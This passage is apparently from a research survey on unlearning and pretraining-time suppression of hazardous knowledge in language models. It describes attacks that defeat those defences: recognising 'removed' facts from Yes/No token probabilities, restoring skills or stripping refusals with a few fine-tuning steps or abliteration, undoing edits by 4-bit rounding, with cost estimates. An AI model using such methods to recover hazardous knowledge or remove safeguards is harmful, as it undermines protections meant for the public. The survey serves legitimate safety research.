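To produce a fact, a model has to find the answer among everything it could write. To recognize it, the model only has to distinguish the answer from a few alternatives. An attacker with a list $C$ of candidates can ask about each one in turn ("Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?") and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

$$\hat{y}_{\text{produce}} = \arg\max_{y}\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{recognize}} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\,\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, c)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, c)+P(\text{No} \mid x, c)}.$$

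This can work even if the model answers "No" every time, as long as it is least confident about the "No" for the right candidate. The method requires token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can read.

The table shows how far the two abilities came apart in three experiments.

| Experiment | Producing the answer | Recognizing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, model trained to refuse | 0% | 91% |
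| Geography, deepest RMU edits | 47–60% | 100% |
| Film directors, after abliteration | 0–46% | 94–99% |

The most informative result comes from RMU, which Proud and Fram tried in 24 configurations on two models, editing at layer 9, 18 or 27. In the eight runs at layer 27, the models became much worse at ranking possible completions of a statement, but the facts were still easy to recover, since the Yes-or-No comparison picked the true answer for every one. All 24 configurations also harmed the models' other abilities beyond the set limits, so none would have been fit for release.

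The results for the refusal-trained models are weaker evidence. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, generated the candidate answers, and the 91% figure covers only questions where its list included the right answer. Across all 159 questions, the attack succeeded 83.7% of the time. Choosing the small model's most frequent answer would have succeeded 85.2% of the time, so the attacker gained nothing from the larger model. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of these facts while planning the experiment.

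The film experiment has more serious problems, which the paper acknowledges. The experiment measured production and recognition on different questions. It also included only attacks that left recognition at 90% or higher, which guaranteed a high figure in the last column. The attacks were designed to remove refusals rather than restore memory, so a different attack might have recovered more of the directors' names.

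A model's ability to recognize correct answers helps an attacker more if the attacker can list the possible answers. An attacker can try every plausible year for a person's birth year, or the common diseases for a diagnosis, but can't list every possible street address. For hazardous biology, a model that can only recognize correct steps could still check a plan written by someone else or by another model.

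Recognition does not always survive RMU. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) measured recognition from a model's activations instead of its replies. He recorded the activations at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. Using questions the model could answer, he calculated the average difference between the activations for right and wrong options, then used that direction to pick answers to new questions. When he told eight models to hide their knowledge, this method still picked the right answer 70% to 87% of the time.

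Applying RMU to Gemma-2-9b reduced its accuracy on WMDP questions from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. Unlearning only cybersecurity also reduced recognition of biology answers, from 91% to 68%, so some of the loss was a side effect.

Dingeto treats a low reading as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but doesn't claim that retraining could never restore it. That caution is needed because RMU scrambles the same activations that his method reads. In an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 91% to 46%, yet Łucki and colleagues restored almost all of an RMU Zephyr-7B's accuracy with ten harmless texts. The method is therefore better at detecting remaining knowledge than at showing that it is gone.

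The way a researcher scores multiple-choice questions can change whether unlearned knowledge appears to return after fine-tuning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares two ways of scoring the same model, by the probability of each option's letter and by the average probability of the words in each option. Fine-tuning restored the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under word scoring.

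### Perl collapses, then returns

In the skill experiments, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Before the edit, the model succeeded in 93.9% of its attempts at 33 Perl problems. Its success rate fell gradually to 45.5% at training step 367, then dropped to 11.4% by step 373. A developer who checked every ten steps might have found the skill half removed at one check and almost gone at the next.

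They measured only one run this closely. In eight other runs, they checked every 11 to 15 steps around the same stage, and the model lost 13–45% of its original Perl performance between one check and the next. RepNoise, which pushes activations toward random noise, caused more abrupt losses. In all eight of its runs, a single step raised the share of original performance lost from 55–64% to 76–93%. Further training cut success in Bash by more than 20 percentage points.

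The probability a model assigns to correct Perl code is a poor guide to how much Perl skill unlearning has removed. A developer might use it to decide when to stop training, because running programs to test the model is slow. When this probability had fallen past the same threshold, models trained with RepNoise had lost 76% to 93% of their Perl performance, but those trained with NPO had lost only 8% to 15%.

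Success may collapse suddenly partly because a program needs many correct choices in a row. If a program requires 100 choices and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the program works with probability $p^{100}$. A fall in $p$ from 99.2% to 97.9% would cut success from 45% to 12%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because editing only layer 6 lowered Perl success smoothly under the same test. Edits to many layers also made the model produce truncated or empty replies, which suggests that they damaged something more general.

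Single-layer editing was the only approach that reached the target without breaching the damage limits in all five runs. When Proud and Fram edited more layers, at most two of five runs did so. The target was modest, though, because the model had to lose only a little over half of its Perl performance and could still solve around two-fifths of the problems. They also picked the stopping point afterward, from saved copies of the model. When they tried to stop all-layer runs while they were in progress, three of five damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target. The same happened in all five additional runs with Bash added to the retain set.

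The clean single-layer edits were also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five models.

Film facts were somewhat easier than Perl to remove without side damage. Every choice of layers produced at least two clean runs out of five, including the choices that almost always failed on Perl. The comparison is rough because the targets and stopping rules differed. Still, it makes sense that a skill would be harder to isolate than a fact. A director's name is useful for few other tasks, whereas a model that writes Perl uses much of the same knowledge of loops, variables and text handling when it writes Python.

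### Regaining a skill and learning it for the first time

Eight examples could hardly teach Perl to a model that knew no programming, but this model still knew Python and Bash. It may have rebuilt its Perl from those languages rather than recovering hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger left skills out of their experiments because of this ambiguity.

An experiment with chess helps separate the two explanations. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict chess moves. Some models never received a training signal for responding to check. Others learned to respond and then lost the skill, for example through gradient ascent or RMU. Starting from the same level of performance, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training data to learn it as the others needed to relearn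 it.

The unlearned models recovered the skill with almost no relevant data. Marosi and Antal resumed training on chess with no feedback about replies to check. Within 12 steps, models unlearned by gradient ascent put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes rather than moves that left the king in check. For models that had never learned the skill, this figure changed by less than three percentage points. Gradient ascent had therefore suppressed the skill, and general chess training was enough to restore it.

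The advantage was smaller for grammar. In a model of English text, gradient ascent never reduced performance on subject–verb agreement to the level of a model that hadn't been trained on it. Models that had never learned agreement needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much data to learn it as the unlearned models needed to relearn it.

A model can learn a skill from little data even if it never had the skill before. The chess models that had not been trained on check learned it with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted training. To find out why, Marosi and Antal taught the same models a scrambled version of the rule, which was about as hard for a new model to learn as the real one. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. They had evidently learned much of what they needed for the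 real rule from the rest of chess.

For the same reason, perfectly removing Perl might protect less than perfectly removing a person's birthday. The model can use its knowledge of Python to relearn Perl, but nothing else it knows implies the birthday. Some facts are more like skills in this respect. Marosi and Antal withheld training on national capitals from a 7-billion-parameter model, which later needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the true one. Many other facts about a country point to its capital, so geography may be a poor stand-in for private information.

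Unlearning can also leave a skill easy to relearn even when the model scores zero on tests of it. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an experiment in which unlearning cut the pass rate on a set of programming problems to zero, and takes this as near-complete removal of coding ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why such a score isn't enough evidence of removal. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on arithmetic, then tried to remove Korean from the first and multiplication and division from the second. In one test, they trained each model to copy the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted material. Each came to behave almost identically to the model it copied, but relearned the unwanted skill much faster than that model learned it.

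A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned the material about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. Copying outputs passed on the behaviour without the hidden skill. UNDO, a version that needs less computation, partly overwrites the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the damage by copying outputs. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. This is a promising way to remove a skill, but it works by destroying much of the model and using more computation to rebuild it. Proud and Fram plan to test a related approach.

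### Finding the right weights first

A developer might avoid much of this damage by first finding the weights that matter for the target. Proud and Fram tried four methods of finding them, and none clearly beat ordinary unlearning. One method split several layers of a small Qwen model into components and deleted those associated with certain facts about films. Accuracy on those facts fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on neighbouring facts dropped too. Ordinary RMU lowered accuracy on the target facts by about 70 percentage points, but Proud and Fram didn't check the side damage from a reduction that large.

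Another method, PISCES, edits internal features associated with a topic, such as Harry Potter. It resisted recovery better than RMU, but so did some edits to randomly chosen features. The benefit may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than from choosing the right features.

They also tried resetting the numbers that represent particular names when text enters a model. Recall fell to 6%, and transplanting those numbers from a similar model restored it to 77–82%. But the same transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a comparison model trained without text about those names. The transplanted numbers therefore contained facts themselves, so the recovery doesn't prove that the facts had survived deeper in the network.

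### Edits too small to save

Merely saving a model can undo a small unlearning edit, because saving can round the weights. Training software usually keeps weights in a 32-bit format, but developers often publish them in a 16-bit format called bf16, which stores fewer digits. Near a weight of 0.0123, bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves that weight by less than 0.00003, saving it in bf16 rounds it back to its old value.

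This misleads a tester who measures forgetting during training, because the published file may show less of it. In early Perl runs with gradient ascent and SimNPO, Proud and Fram found that the drop in the probability of correct code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than during training. The two measurements also used different arithmetic, so rounding may not explain all of the difference. A follow-up test of this effect on unlearning was inconclusive.

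Their evidence is clearer for attacks, where rounding can make a defence look stronger than it is. The gentlest attack used eight Perl examples and very small training steps, and 82% of the performance it recovered disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16 bits. With steps ten times as large, almost all of the recovered performance remained. Rounding therefore doesn't protect the model, because an attacker can take larger steps or run the model in 32 bits.

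Counting changed weights can't replace testing the model's behavior. In another experiment, Proud and Fram fine-tuned small models to stop refusing. Saving the models in bf16 erased 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes, but it changed the number of harmful requests they complied with by at most eight out of 200.

Many people round weights much further, to 4 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, among methods that tried to preserve the model's usefulness, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that the steps between 4-bit values are often larger than the changes made by gradient ascent or NPO, so rounding can erase those changes. At 8 bits, the steps are usually small enough to preserve them.

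More recent results show that the effect of rounding depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested several methods on news articles and books. Rounding to 4 bits raised SimNPO's score on one measure of remembered text from 0 to 71, but lowered RMU's scores on every measure. The scores of the paper's own method stayed low after rounding. Those of the method proposed in *KUDA* (2026) mostly stayed low too, although 4-bit rounding reduced some of that model's general ability. A developer can therefore solve the rounding problem by choosing a suitable method, but the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks, as RMU is to fine-tuning.

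### How developers decide whether to release

Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing after abliteration, and 89% to nearly 100% of refusals survived it, but eight steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove them. Conversely, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards built against fine-tuning failed against attackers who didn't fine-tune.

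OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 without relying on unlearning. It had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, but it justified the release mainly with the results of an attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests until it almost never refused.

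They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which unlearning researchers try to make models fail. This was a much harder test than fine-tuning on a few dozen texts, because the attacker could teach the model new skills as well as recover old ones.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two performed about equally on tests from SecureBio, an outside organization.

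Cybersecurity training made little difference. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

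This was reasonable evidence about gpt-oss, but it depended on the model's general weakness, which developers were working hard to fix. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites that report as a reason not to publish weights indiscriminately.

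Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling. The model was also available for fine-tuning on the company's own service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Before release, the company ran internal tests, gave early access to four outside organizations and fine-tuned the model to look for its worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Thinking Machines would also like to reduce dangerous specialized knowledge by choosing training data or editing a finished model, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution."

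Proud and Fram's results support that description. They conclude that unlearning after training isn't enough on its own to justify a release, but also say that open models aren't yet capable enough for removal to be critical. Their experiments used small models, so they could not test the second claim.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked, in part, how much risk their model would add to that from existing open models. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone. Each new model might be only slightly more capable than the last, so every release could look acceptable while the total risk from open models became high.

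## Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In Proud and Fram's scenario, the developer discovers a dangerous capability after training, when the knowledge is already in the weights. A developer training a new model can instead try to stop it from learning the knowledge.

Suppressing knowledge during pretraining should protect better against an attacker who has the weights than removing it afterwards, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. The attacker needs text that contains the knowledge and has to teach it to the model from the start. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, this took much more data than relearning. But attackers often have suitable data, and a model that knows a lot of related science may learn the missing part quickly.

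### Filtering out biology

In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They left hazardous biology out of the training data for some of the models and used no unlearning.

A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

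A model can score 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test and showed no loss of ability outside biology.

The attacker then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to restore. O'Brien and colleagues published the models,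 which has let other researchers re-examine their resistance.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that even a ten-thousand-step attack costs only about $50 in processor time. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

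Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped this, including when it was added to filtered models, but no defence held once the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Stephen Casper's comment in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" is therefore too strong. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may add little in this case, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves.

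Besides filtering out text, they trained models on deliberately false versions of the biology papers. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess, and that errors inserted one document at a time did not teach the models a coherent false belief.

### One step back in every fifty

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) introduced a simpler way to suppress knowledge of a subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to about one billion parameters. They ranked educational web pages by medical content with a classifier, then removed the highest-ranking pages until they had cut 20% of the text. They used the most medical quarter of what they removed as the forget set.

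Training then proceeded normally on the remaining text, $D_\rho$, except that after every 50 steps the model took one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, $D_F$. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; D_\rho), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; D_F).$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ makes the ascent step larger. Glarou and Jaggi set $c$ to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

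The attacker fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers from PubMed. If $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ tokens of this training and $\bar\theta$ for a model trained on the unfiltered text, the measure of resistance is

$$T = \min\{\,n : \ell_{\text{PubMed}}(\theta_n) \le \ell_{\text{PubMed}}(\bar\theta)\,\}.$$

$T$ is the amount of medical text the protected model must be fine-tuned on to predict unseen PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did before any fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the step size that reached this point fastest.

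The table gives $T$ in millions of tokens. Token filtering removes individual medical words and phrases as well as whole medical documents. RMU started from the filtered model and used as much medical text as DETER did.

| Model size (millions of parameters) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
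| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

RMU added little to filtering at any model size, whereas DETER's advantage grew quickly with model size. It grew even between the two largest models, although Glarou and Jaggi used weaker ascent steps for the larger one.

Of the subjects the model was supposed to keep, biology is the closest to the suppressed knowledge. The next table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with the unfiltered model. Higher numbers mean more damage.

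| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

In the largest model, most of DETER's damage to biology performance came from the filtering it builds on, and the ascent steps added only 0.15. In the smallest model, the total damage was 1.01, compared with 0.49 for filtering alone. Weaker ascent steps may explain some of the improvement at the largest size, but the damage had already fallen to 0.70 in the 521-million-parameter model, where the ascent steps were as strong as in the smaller models.

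Gradient ascent's success here is surprising because it tends to destroy general ability when applied to a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary training keeps rebuilding what the model needs for other subjects, while each ascent step opposes only the medical predictions. They also tried six gentler or more precise objectives on the smallest model, such as pushing its predictions toward those of a weaker model, but plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off.

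Training software combines each gradient with running averages of earlier ones, and the result depends on whether the two kinds of step share those averages. Glarou and Jaggi kept them separate. Sharing them made a 224-million-parameter model less resistant to the attack overall. The loss on medical text rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack, so a developer who measured only the initial rise would have chosen the worse version. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology text by 54.1 instead of 2.0.

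Starting the ascent steps later, after 60% of pretraining, made the models harder to retrain but usually damaged their knowledge of biology more. Early in training, the parts of a model used for medicine may not yet be separate from the parts used for everything else.

### How much protection two million tokens buys

An attacker could defeat DETER easily. The attack uses 2.09 million tokens, which is 0.010% of what the largest model was pretrained on and far less than PubMed contains. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, the training would take about 40 seconds on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres, running at a third of its peak speed. Even if a model 100 times as large also needed 100 times as many tokens, the attack would take about 110 hours on one H100 and cost a few hundred dollars at typical rental prices.

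The choice of measure may also exaggerate the difference between methods. The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, which is too little text to contain all the medicine that a fifth of the training text could have taught. Much of the early improvement probably came from learning how PubMed papers are written, because the models had trained on web pages. If so, $T$ partly measures how fast a model adapts to a style.

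Results on medical questions give some support to this worry. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining budget, about 16 million tokens for the largest. DETER was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so its advantage wasn't only about style. But by then it did no worse than the model with token filtering, which had needed only a ninth as many tokens as DETER to reach the target loss on PubMed text.

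They also trained each model only once and did not test whether any could help with something dangerous. Medicine may be a poor guide to hazardous biology, which is a smaller and less clearly marked part of the literature. The growth with model size is promising enough to justify testing a much larger model, but not yet publishing one.

### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Filtering and DETER both produce a model that performs poorly on the unwanted subject for every user. Another approach lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to weights the developer can delete.

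In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), working largely at Anthropic, developed one version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small group of weights in each layer, made up of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. The label of the text determines what happens in each training step.

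| Training text | During the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Because the model has practised without them, it can still handle other subjects.

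Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other articles. Its loss on biology returned to that of an ordinary model after 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology. A model with RMU took 50 steps and 13 million tokens. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science also took 350 steps, so masking was about as hard to undo as very strict filtering.

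The 92 million tokens can't be compared with DETER's 2.09 million because the attackers had different targets. Shilov and colleagues' ordinary model had trained on Wikipedia's biology section, about 137 million tokens, and the attacker had to match its performance on more of the same kind of text. In DETER, the attacker had to match a model that had learned medicine from web pages and was tested on research papers. In Shilov and colleagues' test, undoing the filtering of only the biology articles took 85 million tokens, while in Glarou and Jaggi's test, undoing filtering in a model of similar size took 0.12 million.

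Masking also tolerates wrong labels better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved set of weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Once the reserved weights have specialized in Spanish, the model mainly uses them to process any Spanish text, so training on unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. With filtering, the model learns fully from every document the filter misses.

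Training took about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. These models are very small, and Shilov and colleagues, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured loss rather than dangerous ability. They expect the model to be as vulnerable as one trained on filtered data when the attacker puts the knowledge in the prompt.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divide the network much more finely. Their models, called NULLs, do not need anyone to label text as hazardous. Every source, such as a Wikipedia article, gets its own random selection of units from a shared pool of "sinks". If $h$ is the list of feed-forward activations and $s$ is the source, the layer passes on

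$$h' = h \odot m(s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The mask $m(s)$ is one for the 500 "backbone" units that every text uses and for the source's own 100 sinks, and zero for the rest of the 8,000 sinks. To unlearn a source, the developer stops using its mask.

Facts that appear in only one article end up in that article's sinks because of interference. The backbone units are updated on all six million articles, and these updates tend to overwrite a fact that comes up rarely. Each sink is active for only about one article in 80, so fewer updates can overwrite the fact there. Once the sinks predict the fact well, little error remains to train it into the backbone. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the backbone instead.

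In a one-billion-parameter model, switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only there and kept those it shared with other articles, much as retraining without the article would. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. The model with the sinks switched off and the retrained model could both still answer some questions that only the deleted article had addressed, by inferring the answers from what remained.

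Ghosal and colleagues also tested relearning on a second model, trained on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books. The attacker fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. Fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps. With the books' sinks switched off, the model learned about as fast as a model retrained without the books. An automated search for prompts that would make the model recite the books worked no better than on the retrained model.

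That test switched the sinks off but left them in the model file. Anyone with the weights and the rule for generating masks could switch them back on, so a developer who publishes the model would have to set those units to zero permanently. Zeroing the sinks of one article is harmless, because any other article shares only one or two of its 100 sinks with it on average. But each deletion destroys 1.25% of the pool, and about 55 random deletions would destroy half of it. With the settings of the Wikipedia model, NULLs therefore suit a hosted service with many deletion requests, or a published model with a few large deletions.

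Both designs must be in place before the model learns the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the masking rule to a model that had finished pretraining. After the parts meant to hold the hazardous knowledge were removed, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because the rule doesn't remove knowledge already in the original weights. The paper's full method moves some of that knowledge out, but still needs an extra unlearning stage to remove the rest.

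Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of separate weights so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the effect on the removed subject grew with model size. A developer could therefore train one model and give virologists access to the virology module while withholding it from the public. In their attack, they fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

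### Viral proteins

Developers of specialized biology models already rely on data filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Until October 2026, nobody had measured how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore in such a model compared with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

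Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, did this for protein language models. These models learn by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change what a protein does. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the same collection of proteins. The widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the collection.

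Filtering viral proteins out of the training data hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins at any model size, but it reduced performance on viral ones, especially in larger models. Predictions of mutation effects improved for both groups from the smallest model to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins got 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones.

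Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The paper goes further and concludes that filtering isn't durable against someone with modest computing resources and the right data, most of which is public for viral proteins.

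The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. Filtering generally reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had performed best, so a filter can look effective on average but barely affect performance on a virus that a defender worries about. None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links such scores to biological risk.

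The skill needed to fine-tune a model may stop more people than the price does. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding agents may help people remove such safeguards, and describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than block them.

### Which knowledge a developer can isolate

Knowledge is easiest to isolate when it can be identified by its source. A developer can tell which text came from a Harry Potter book, and biologists have already sorted proteins by the virus they come from. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families from a 650-million-parameter model's training data, the model got worse mostly on those families. They consider this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to sequence data from dangerous viruses, because a model apparently can't make up for the missing data by training on other viruses.

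A private person's details may be harder to remove than these examples suggest. NULLs can remove an article about someone, but if that person's address appears on several websites, the model may store it as shared knowledge in the backbone. To prevent this, the developer would have to group all the pages about that person into one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues say removal requests that don't match a source chosen in advance remain an unsolved problem.

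Hazardous biology has no such clear label. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous. A looser filter would let more hazardous text through. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that when Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its training data, accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing. The model kept its useful abilities, but evidently it also kept much of the harmful knowledge.

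Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because some facts have both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker both need to know how a virus enters a cell. Masking handles this overlap somewhat better than filtering does. With masking, Shilov and colleagues' model retained more medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model, and less biology than the model trained without biology articles. But no method can remove a fact for harmful uses while keeping it for legitimate ones. In NULLs, a fact that appears in many textbooks goes into the backbone, and removing it would require treating all of those textbooks as one source.

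Skill at finding software flaws is probably even harder to isolate. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, while the main network learned from ordinary code. Deleting the module makes the model worse at predicting papers about attacks, but the model keeps its general programming ability, which an attacker could use to rebuild much of the skill. To prevent that, the developer would have to leave out most of the code, and few people would want the resulting model.

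## Whether removing information guarantees slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues proved in October 2026 that keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model, or removing it afterwards, doesn't guarantee the slow retraining that developers hope for. A model can hold no information about a harmful answer and still learn it in a single training update. They also suggest that filtering may add little or no protection to real models, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

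### Recovery time and certificates

The attacker here has white-box access and fine-tunes the model on data about the forbidden subject. Tamper resistance is then a recovery time. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ for the loss on the attacker's data and $\kappa$ for the loss at which the attack counts as a success, the recovery time is

$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le \kappa\,\}.$$

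Here $A$ is the attack, including its optimizer and step size, so a model has no single recovery time.

A certificate turns some measurement of the released model, $\gamma(\theta)$, into a guaranteed minimum recovery time, $B$. It must satisfy

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau(\theta; A)$$

for every attack on an agreed list and every model it covers. For example, a developer might want to certify that any model with zero information about a pathogen needs at least 1,000 updates to learn about it. A single zero-information model that needs only five would refute this.

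Rosati and colleagues consider two measurements based on mutual information, the quantity used in Deeb and Roger's test of removal. One is the information the weights hold about a harmful dataset, and filtering reduces it to zero. The other is the information the model's internal representation holds about the right answers, and unlearning tries to remove it.

### One model, many sets of weights

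The argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model. In an attention layer, the model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product, and so every output, unchanged. The change is easy to reverse, so the new weights hold exactly as much information as the old ones.

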